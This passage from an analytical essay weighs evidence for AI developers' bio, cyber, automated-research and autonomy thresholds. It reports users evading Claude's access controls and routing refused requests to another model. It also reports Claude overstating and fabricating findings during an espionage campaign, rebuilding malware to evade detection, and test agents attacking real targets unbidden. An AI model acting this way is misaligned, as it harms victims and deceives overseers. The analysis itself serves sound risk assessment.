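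This is only an illustration. The survey counted any human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage, so it includes accidents and some outbreaks with fewer than 100,000 deaths. But at Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths, the same 0.4 percentage points would mean 10,000 expected deaths a year.

The forecasters did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. Their median prediction for the AI group in a repeat of the trial was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before SecureBio and RAND reported that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back.

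A later poll found more concern. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts, and 70% thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will within two to three years. This suggests the worry extends well beyond AI developers. But a "meaningful" increase could be a large multiple of a very small risk, and the virologists' poor predictions show that expertise in a related field doesn't guarantee good judgement about AI.

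### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on September 10, 2026, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. The table separates what Anthropic saw on its platform from what it concluded.

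| Subject | What Anthropic observed | What Anthropic inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | A request for help with a grant application to make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity, with the work planned at a military institute. A filter blocked it. Claude later helped to edit the project's research material. | The project had gone beyond a funding proposal. |
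| Bird flu | A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how the virus adapts to mammals. | The plan was at an early stage, and the group probably had samples of the virus. Claude's help was limited. |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed experiment would weaken a virus. | The same knowledge could help someone to preserve or strengthen a virus. |
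| Animal venoms | A researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for improving them, with the stated aim of finding new medicines. | The system could also produce harmful compounds. |
| Toxins | A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports. | The researcher was deliberately hiding which toxins and viral proteins the work involved. |

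Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It says the cases are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It concludes that researchers linked to states of concern regularly evade its access controls, often knowing that their work has both peaceful and harmful uses.

Anthropic's filters, designed to stop novices from making known weapons, let most of the venom and toxin work through. The company banned those researchers for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service. Headlines such as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* made the events sound more dramatic.

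The secrecy could also have an innocent explanation. An unnamed specialist told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that the cases were consistent with legitimate scientists getting around regional blocks to use the same tools as their American and European colleagues. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said that the pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement does not imply a weapons programme either, since the American military also studies infectious diseases.

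Nobody is known to have made a weapon or hurt anyone in these cases, so they don't prove harm. They don't establish uplift either, because there is no way to tell how far the scientists would have got without Claude. In the chikungunya case, the service that gave researchers access to Claude had a system for sending refused requests to another company's model.

These cases are still some evidence, of a kind that uplift studies can't supply. They show that people with scientific training, some of whom probably have access to dangerous viruses, want AI's help with research that could make a pathogen more dangerous, and that some users will hide their location to get it.

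The cases mostly involved working scientists, several with state support, rather than the novices or lone attackers covered by the lower biological thresholds. They are therefore more relevant to the upper thresholds, and provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could enable a novice to carry out a biological attack.

Anthropic describes its examples as the most notable ones it found, not as typical misuse. It found about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, and most were ordinary civilian science. It also uses the examples to argue for offering its most advanced biology capabilities only to verified users. Its account could still be true, but outsiders can't check its judgements without the details it withheld.

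Governments may be better placed to do so. Koblentz told Gounder that he would judge whether such research belonged to a weapons programme by looking at the scientists' publications, institutions and funding, and at any other evidence that the country had one.

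## Does the cyber threshold rest on observed harm?

Criminals and spies already use AI to break into computers and steal data, so some harm from AI in cyberattacks has been observed. But no recorded case comes near the scale of damage that OpenAI's cyber thresholds are supposed to prevent.

Cyberattacks are much easier to study than biological attacks because they are far more common. Attackers constantly probe computers, leaving traces that victims, security firms and governments can examine. When attackers use a commercial AI model, its developer may also have a record of their requests.

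OpenAI's cyber thresholds are meant to catch models that make large-scale attacks much easier (High) or can defeat hardened targets without human help (Critical). An AI-assisted theft of customer records supports one part of that threat model, that AI can do an attacker's work. It doesn't show that the damage could reach the company's bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.

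### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic described the best-known case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). It blamed the attacks on a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into some of them. People chose the targets, but Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps.

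Outsiders had little evidence they could use to check Anthropic's account. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, notes that some researchers urged caution because independent validation was limited. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would help other defenders look for the same attackers. Anthropic admitted that Claude had often overstated its findings and had sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work.

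These doubts mostly concern how independent and effective the AI was, not whether the attack took place. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later wrote in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the group had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, but they work for Anthropic, so this is not independent confirmation. They also report that the group connected Claude to existing open-source hacking tools, which suggests that the AI mainly added speed and labour.

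### Misuse in 2026

Anthropic gave more detail in September 2026, in the same publication as its five biology cases. This time it included some technical traces, such as attackers' internet addresses. The table shows four of the operations it described.

| Attackers | Reported outcome | AI's reported role |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-linked espionage group | Stole email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. | Ran much of the operation, and rebuilt the group's malware when security products detected it. |
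| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Took over a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Also got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. | In one theft from several companies, AI agents did nearly all the work. |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Targeted about fifty organisations. Took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency. | Looked for unknown flaws in security products, even while the operators were away. |
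| One French-speaking activist | Took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including users' political opinions. | Helped to write attack tools and to manage other AI agents. |

These attacks had real victims, but it is harder to say how much less damage they would have done without AI. Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the extra harm attackers did because they had AI, but it could observe only the attacks that used AI. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, so its affiliates would probably have stolen a lot of data without AI. The activist is a better example of uplift, since Anthropic thinks a campaign like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. But the company doesn't report how skilled the activist already was.

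Some support comes from outside Anthropic. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own account of a method the Russian-linked group had used to reach hotel guests' devices. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts, discussed AI cyber risk largely in hypothetical terms in 2025 but described real incidents in 2026.

The September cases are not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues examined a broader group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Attackers mostly used Claude for preparation. They used it to develop tools on 69% of the accounts, and to move through a network after breaking in on only 6.5%.

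Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of that year and 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their score measures how worrying an account's behaviour was rather than how much damage it did, so an account can score highly without a known victim. The increase is therefore evidence that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but not that they are succeeding more often.

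### Was Mythos Preview hype?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software, and offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the company made this decision on its own judgement.

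Sceptics soon accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes one who suspected the claims were "overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. *The Myths of Mythos*, from the European-policy think tank CEPA, attributes some of the alarm to a publicity campaign for regulatory capture. It also argues that the major intelligence powers have probably had similar abilities for years, and that Mythos simply makes it cheaper to find and exploit flaws.

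Even if that is right, it doesn't count against a cyber threshold. If a criminal gang could now do what only a large intelligence agency could do before, that would meet OpenAI's "net new" condition.

It is less clear how far Mythos Preview lowers the skill attackers need. An unnamed source in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said the model could find more flaws than earlier models could, and with less detailed instructions. But according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), early users found they still needed skilled people to direct such models and check their results.

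Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) is the most careful review of the public evidence. It separates two steps an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and developing an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of the flaw.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, while others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

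The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In April, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. But Project Glasswing had paid for much more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, provided a useful comparison because other AI tools had reportedly already scanned its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantages in this area were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

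Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. However, the reporter Quinn noted that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, which is the ability OpenAI's Critical threshold describes.

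So the claim that the fears are hype is wrong about exploit development, has some merit for finding flaws, and remains unresolved for attacks on strong defences. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos-class models up to August 2026. That could mean that the restrictions and safeguards worked, that the danger was smaller than the company feared, or that the company missed some misuse.

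### Twice as many flaws, the same share exploited

If AI were making attackers much more effective, the effect should eventually appear in figures for software as a whole. The number of entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws has risen sharply. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for the year by November 13, 2026. Another tracker counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the new entries to people using AI to search for flaws.

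Attackers have exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that VulnCheck says has been stable. But the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total, from about 670 (1.4% of 48,150) to the 1,363 that VulnCheck has already listed for 2026. The stable share therefore doesn't show that AI has added many flaws to the catalogue without helping attackers.

The stable exploited share is mildly bad news, because it should have fallen by about half if AI had only helped defenders find flaws that attackers ignored. Google's figures support this reading. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that the number of exploitations also grew by almost 100%. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace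 of both discovery and exploitation.

The counts still don't show how much of the increase AI caused. Security firms may have become better at noticing attacks, and attackers may have had more published flaws to choose from. A flaw that a spy used against a single office also counts the same as one that criminals used against a million computers.

An older series gives the critics more support. Google counts zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. It found 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to Paganini (2026), in *Google GTIG*. If AI was already helping attackers discover new flaws in 2025, it wasn't enough to push the count above its 2023 level. But the series ends before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

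Attackers seem to be getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Part of this drop may be due to the surge in newly published flaws, because when more of the known flaws are new, more of the exploited ones will be too. In June, the American cybersecurity agency CISA directed federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days.

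### Who gained more?

So far, using AI to find security flaws has probably helped defenders more than attackers. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's July finding that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI, slightly less than the share for all flaws. It also reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping vulnerability research more than exploitation. Many of the flaws found with AI became public because somebody reported them for repair.

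But finding a flaw protects nobody until a maintainer fixes it and users install the fix, and AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. Since October 26, the curl project has accepted private reports only for serious flaws and asked people to report the rest in public, where more volunteers can help. Its maintainer blamed a wave of reports, many of them from researchers using AI. More than 90% of the reports in recent years concerned less serious flaws.

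Project Glasswing's direct contribution also looks small beside the total. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 of the year's catalogue entries by November 9, or about 0.5%. This share doesn't measure how important the flaws were, but it means the flood of discoveries doesn't depend on one restricted model. Many researchers and companies are searching with other AI tools, and attackers can do the same.

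### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, tested the defenders' advantage. Researchers had noticed bugs there in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they didn't seem exploitable. Earlier in 2026, the security firm Calif developed working exploits with some help from AI (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). The case fits Epoch AI's finding that the clearest recent progress is in exploiting flaws, since the bugs were already known and somebody could now use them.

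The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months helping the largest web hosts prepare before it released the fixes to everyone on October 21. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to October 17, four days earlier. The attackers may have stolen details of the flaws or found the flaws independently.

The expected wave of break-ins did not come. Constantin's *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by October 22, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Japanese banks had gone offline anyway. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists 209,276 attempts on the company's decoy servers by October 28, of which two succeeded, both from the same internet address.

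A smaller and more careful attack was much more successful. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that on October 25 attackers with suspected links to China took full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three of the servers belonged to a network affiliated with the American government, from which the attackers stole login details. Dream, the security firm that discovered the attack, found Claude Code installed on the attackers' systems, along with a hacking platform that used Chinese AI models. The style of the attackers' code also suggested that AI had helped to write it.

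This account of AI-assisted harm didn't come from an AI developer. However, the evidence that AI was involved is circumstantial, and a group capable of this attack might have managed it without AI.

By the end of October, Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted mass hacks, though many servers remained unpatched. He credited this to large hosts receiving the fixes early and to the flaws being hard to exploit. The early fixes suggest that the alarm was justified and that preparation worked, while the difficulty of exploiting the flaws suggests that the danger was smaller than it looked. No one knows what would have happened without the early fixes, so it is unclear which reason mattered more. On December 3, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted.

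### How far the harm falls short of catastrophe

The claim that nobody has observed harm is false for cyberattacks if "harm" means harm of any size. By late 2026, criminals and government spies had used AI to do much of the work of stealing identity records, card details and private email. AI agents have also attacked real systems on their own initiative during tests, but those cases raise the separate issue of controlling the agents.

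If the critics mean catastrophic harm, they are right. None of the operations described here is known to have killed anyone or caused damage in the billions. No cyberattack, with or without AI, has ever met OpenAI's definition. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a 2017 attack that many people consider the costliest in history, did about $10 billion in damage. That total would have to be at least ten times larger to reach the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition.

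The observed cases are better evidence about capability. The 2025 espionage campaign and the ShinyHunters thefts look like early versions of the automated operations that OpenAI's High threshold describes. However, AI did not do everything in these cases, and the public accounts don't establish how well the victims had defended themselves. A developer that set a High threshold in 2023 was forecasting automated attacks, and a good part of that forecast has come true.

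Much less observed harm supports the Critical threshold. OpenAI based its judgement that Astra meets this threshold on evaluations, not on any attack. Little can be concluded from the lack of a disaster since September, because only a few months have passed and OpenAI has put safeguards around the model.

The cyber threat model therefore has a firmer basis than the biological one. People have carried out AI-assisted cyberattacks from beginning to end, but there is no known case of AI helping with a biological attack. The jump in scale is speculative. It could come from a single attack on something like a power grid, and these thefts are little guide to such an attack. But OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require a single event, and 1,000 attacks that cost $200 million each would also add up to $200 billion. The doubling in exploited flaws is more relevant to this kind of accumulated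 harm, though neither VulnCheck's count nor Google's measures how much money victims lost.

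## What evidence supports thresholds for automated AI research?

By late 2026, AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Some measurements therefore support the first steps of this threat model. The later steps, in which progress outpaces the safeguards and a catastrophe follows, are still forecasts.

### From faster research to catastrophe

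In the threat model, AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Each new system is better at that work than the last, so progress keeps speeding up. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cites economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate happen in only months. Developers would then have much less time to test each system, or learn to control it, before the next one arrived.

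Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the first company to automate its research could gain a decisive advantage. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to remove people from the process, which would make it harder to understand what the systems were doing. A developer might eventually lose control of a system or fail to stop someone from stealing it.

| Step | Evidence in late 2026 |
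|---|---|
| AI helps researchers finish tasks faster. | Measured, though the trials and surveys have serious flaws. |
| Faster tasks make new models improve faster. | Measured at one company, with wide uncertainty. |
| Better models speed up research again, and the process repeats. | Extrapolated from about a year of data. |
| Safeguards and security fall behind. | Mostly judgement. |
| Someone loses control of a system or steals it, with catastrophic results. | Judgement. AI agents have acted against instructions, but not on this scale. |

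The argument depends mainly on the third step. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI might double the pace of progress once and then add little more.

### An old theory

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Nobody had built anything like such a machine, so the theory is much older than any evidence for it.

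Some critics, including Maréchal, object to that inheritance. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent, and cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work as an example of that view. They compare AI to electricity and the internet instead.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a narrower criticism in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They write that many forecasts of explosive progress depend on AI automating AI research, but most tests of that ability use tasks whose results are easy to check. They take the possibility of automated AI research seriously and want to test it. They also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will limit how fast society changes.

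The critics are right about where the idea came from, and a theory's age isn't evidence that it's true. But Anthropic's threshold can be met without superintelligence, because it also covers a doubling in the pace of progress that plausibly comes from automation, which a company can try to measure.

Slow adoption by the rest of society is also less reassuring for automated AI research than for a risk like unemployment, because a model can help train its successor before the developer has sold it to anyone. Slow adoption might still give other institutions time to prepare, and Kapoor and colleagues consider that kind of resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

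### What a doubling would mean

The three developers' tests differ considerably. OpenAI's Critical threshold would be met if a step that took 20 weeks in 2024 took four, and that pace lasted several months. Google DeepMind has one level for automating AI research and another for accelerating it. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google says Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither.

Anthropic's doubling sounds more modest than OpenAI's fivefold speedup, but it would still require an enormous increase in research effort. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.)

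In the earlier example, computing power and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold combined gain in one year. If computing power still grows only threefold, methods have to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3), or three normal years of improvement in one (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra estimates that methods would have to advance about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as normal.

Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas, and AI labour can't replace all of it. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments are equally important, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling the pace without more computing power takes nine times as much labour. If experiments were twice as important as labour, it would take 27 times as much.

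Because later ideas are harder to find, Cotra puts the current requirement at roughly ten times the labour, a figure Cotra calls very uncertain. Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten working days in each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would not be equivalent, because they would get in each other's way.

### Sixteen members of staff

These decisions can depend heavily on the opinions of a company's own employees. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, mainly because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Models had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for this kind of ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

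According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

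Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in this way with people whose answers suggested less risk. Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

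METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. METR was more concerned about the survey's wording, because the title named the safety level at stake and the key question came under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR also objected to the reasoning, arguing that AI could greatly speed up progress by writing all the code, running all the experiments and analysing the results, even if people still chose the direction of research. Evidence that a model can't fully automate research therefore doesn't show that the risk is low. Anthropic's current threshold partly addresses this objection because doubling the pace of progress is enough to meet it.

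METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. METR, which critics accuse of alarmism, thus accepted a reassuring conclusion while rejecting the developer's survey as evidence for it, though the survey would have been equally weak evidence for an alarming one.

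By August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reports that in the first week of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By November 10, the company said it had met the threshold.

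### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's best-known measurement is the length of task a model can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a curve to the results and reports the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The newsletter Understanding AI lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling about every five months. *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, uses this trend to argue that AI already automates a major part of AI research.

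The trend is impressive, but "12 hours" is easy to misread. A model that fails half the time can't be relied on for half a day's work unless someone can easily check the result. The human times also come largely from people new to the code. In one comparison, METR found that such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's regular maintainers, so a 12-hour task might take a maintainer between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

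The result also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will reach task lengths of years or even decades at a 50% success rate on software work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. At a 90% success rate, it predicts only hours or days.

Forecasters who used these measurements have become wary of them. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know how long a task an AI must be able to complete before a company could do without its human programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. People also disagree about whether the trend will steepen, and the answer can change a forecast enormously.

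### Can AI do open-ended research?

AI agents did less well when tested on research itself. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. Some of the same researchers argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that benchmarks don't reveal this weakness because they measure narrow tasks with checkable answers.

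Two papers are a very small sample, and a grader who has spent months on a question may favour their own approach. Kapoor and colleagues, who cite the result, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

The result is some evidence that the public models of mid-2026 could not replace a company's researchers. It is weaker evidence against a doubling of the pace, because people can choose the questions while AI does the engineering. Developers also have stronger unreleased models and much more computing power to run them.

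### Do researchers really work faster?

METR's 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed down programmers who thought they were working faster, is now mainly of historical interest. METR tried to repeat it with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that the new sample was missing many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably the most enthusiastic AI users as well. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have contributed. METR concluded that its new estimate probably understated how much AI helped.

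The old trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. Even an accurate impression can mislead, because people with AI may take on extra tasks that were not worth doing before. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) therefore distinguished between doing tasks faster and producing more value.

Measures of code have the same problem. Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). But as METR's Thomas Kwa argues, more code doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same factor. If programming takes half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous only doubles the speed of the whole job, unless the researcher also changes how they work.

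Some of Anthropic's staff seem to have changed how they work. According to Brinsa, one told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more of them. In informal polls answered with emoji, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which Cotra notes is close to the tenfold estimate. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

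### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used an index that combines many benchmark scores to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

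| Basis for the estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

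Faster AI progress doesn't show that AI caused the speedup. An analysis by Epoch AI found that progress had already sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. A later speedup could also come from a new kind of model.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, said AI was speeding up research but it was "hard to say exactly how much".

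Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That conclusion depends partly on the baseline. By Cotra's account, Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest it sustained before AI contributed much, whereas METR used a 19-month average that included a relatively slow stretch. If Anthropic's best earlier pace was 20% above that average, a pace twice the average would be only 1.7 times Anthropic's earlier best (2 ÷ 1.2).

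The claim that nobody has observed AI speeding up AI research is therefore out of date, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Sceptics can fairly complain about Anthropic's redactions, and METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### The forecasts for 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draw on METR's findings. They calculate that AI alone had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its share is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

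The group gets a date of mid-2028 by extending the trend in how much faster staff say they work, and late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7 estimate, and a later date if it also has to match a speedup of only 1.2 in May.

Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic and its staff, so they are not independent. If the true speedup were 1.3, several of the forecasts would shift together. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November was under 4% in the group's most aggressive model. Such a surprise is a good reason to change a forecast, but also to doubt the model behind it. Lifland and colleagues say they have not reached strong conclusions about where the model went wrong.

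Nobody yet knows whether the acceleration will continue. Cotra expects better AI to speed up researchers further, and warns that simply extending this trend leads to superintelligence within a year. But Cotra points out that the supply of human researchers grows at about the old rate while new ideas get harder to find. AI's contribution would therefore have to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace.

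The forecasts also provide little evidence about whether safeguards would fail. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to give such a system safe goals, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. Those beliefs may be right, but faster research is not evidence for either. It only leaves less time to fix the problems if they exist.

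## What evidence supports thresholds for AI acting without human control?

During security tests in 2026, AI agents attacked real people and companies that nobody had told them to attack. These incidents are the best evidence so far for autonomy thresholds, but they support a narrower worry than the one developers began with in 2023. As far as investigators can tell, the agents were trying to finish an assigned task, not to survive or spread.

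### From self-copying to conduct

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, since both would help it reach the goal. The first autonomy tests drew on this idea. In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested whether agents built on GPT-4 and Claude could gain resources, copy themselves to new computers and adapt to obstacles. It gave the agents 12 tasks, such as setting up a language model on a new server, and they completed only the easiest.

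Those tests measured only ability, so a model that could copy itself would have counted as dangerous even if it never tried to. Anthropic's current threshold instead concerns sabotage by systems that people rely on heavily. In assessing that risk in its August risk report, Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much in secret, that the misbehaviour it knows about is unlikely to cause great harm, that severe hidden misbehaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. Only the first of these claims concerns capability, while the rest depend on how the models behave and how well people watch them.

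Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls testing for misbehaviour "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what a model can do. Testers can prove that a model has an ability by seeing it succeed once, but they can't prove that it will behave well in untested situations, even after a thousand runs without misbehaviour.

### The case against staged tests

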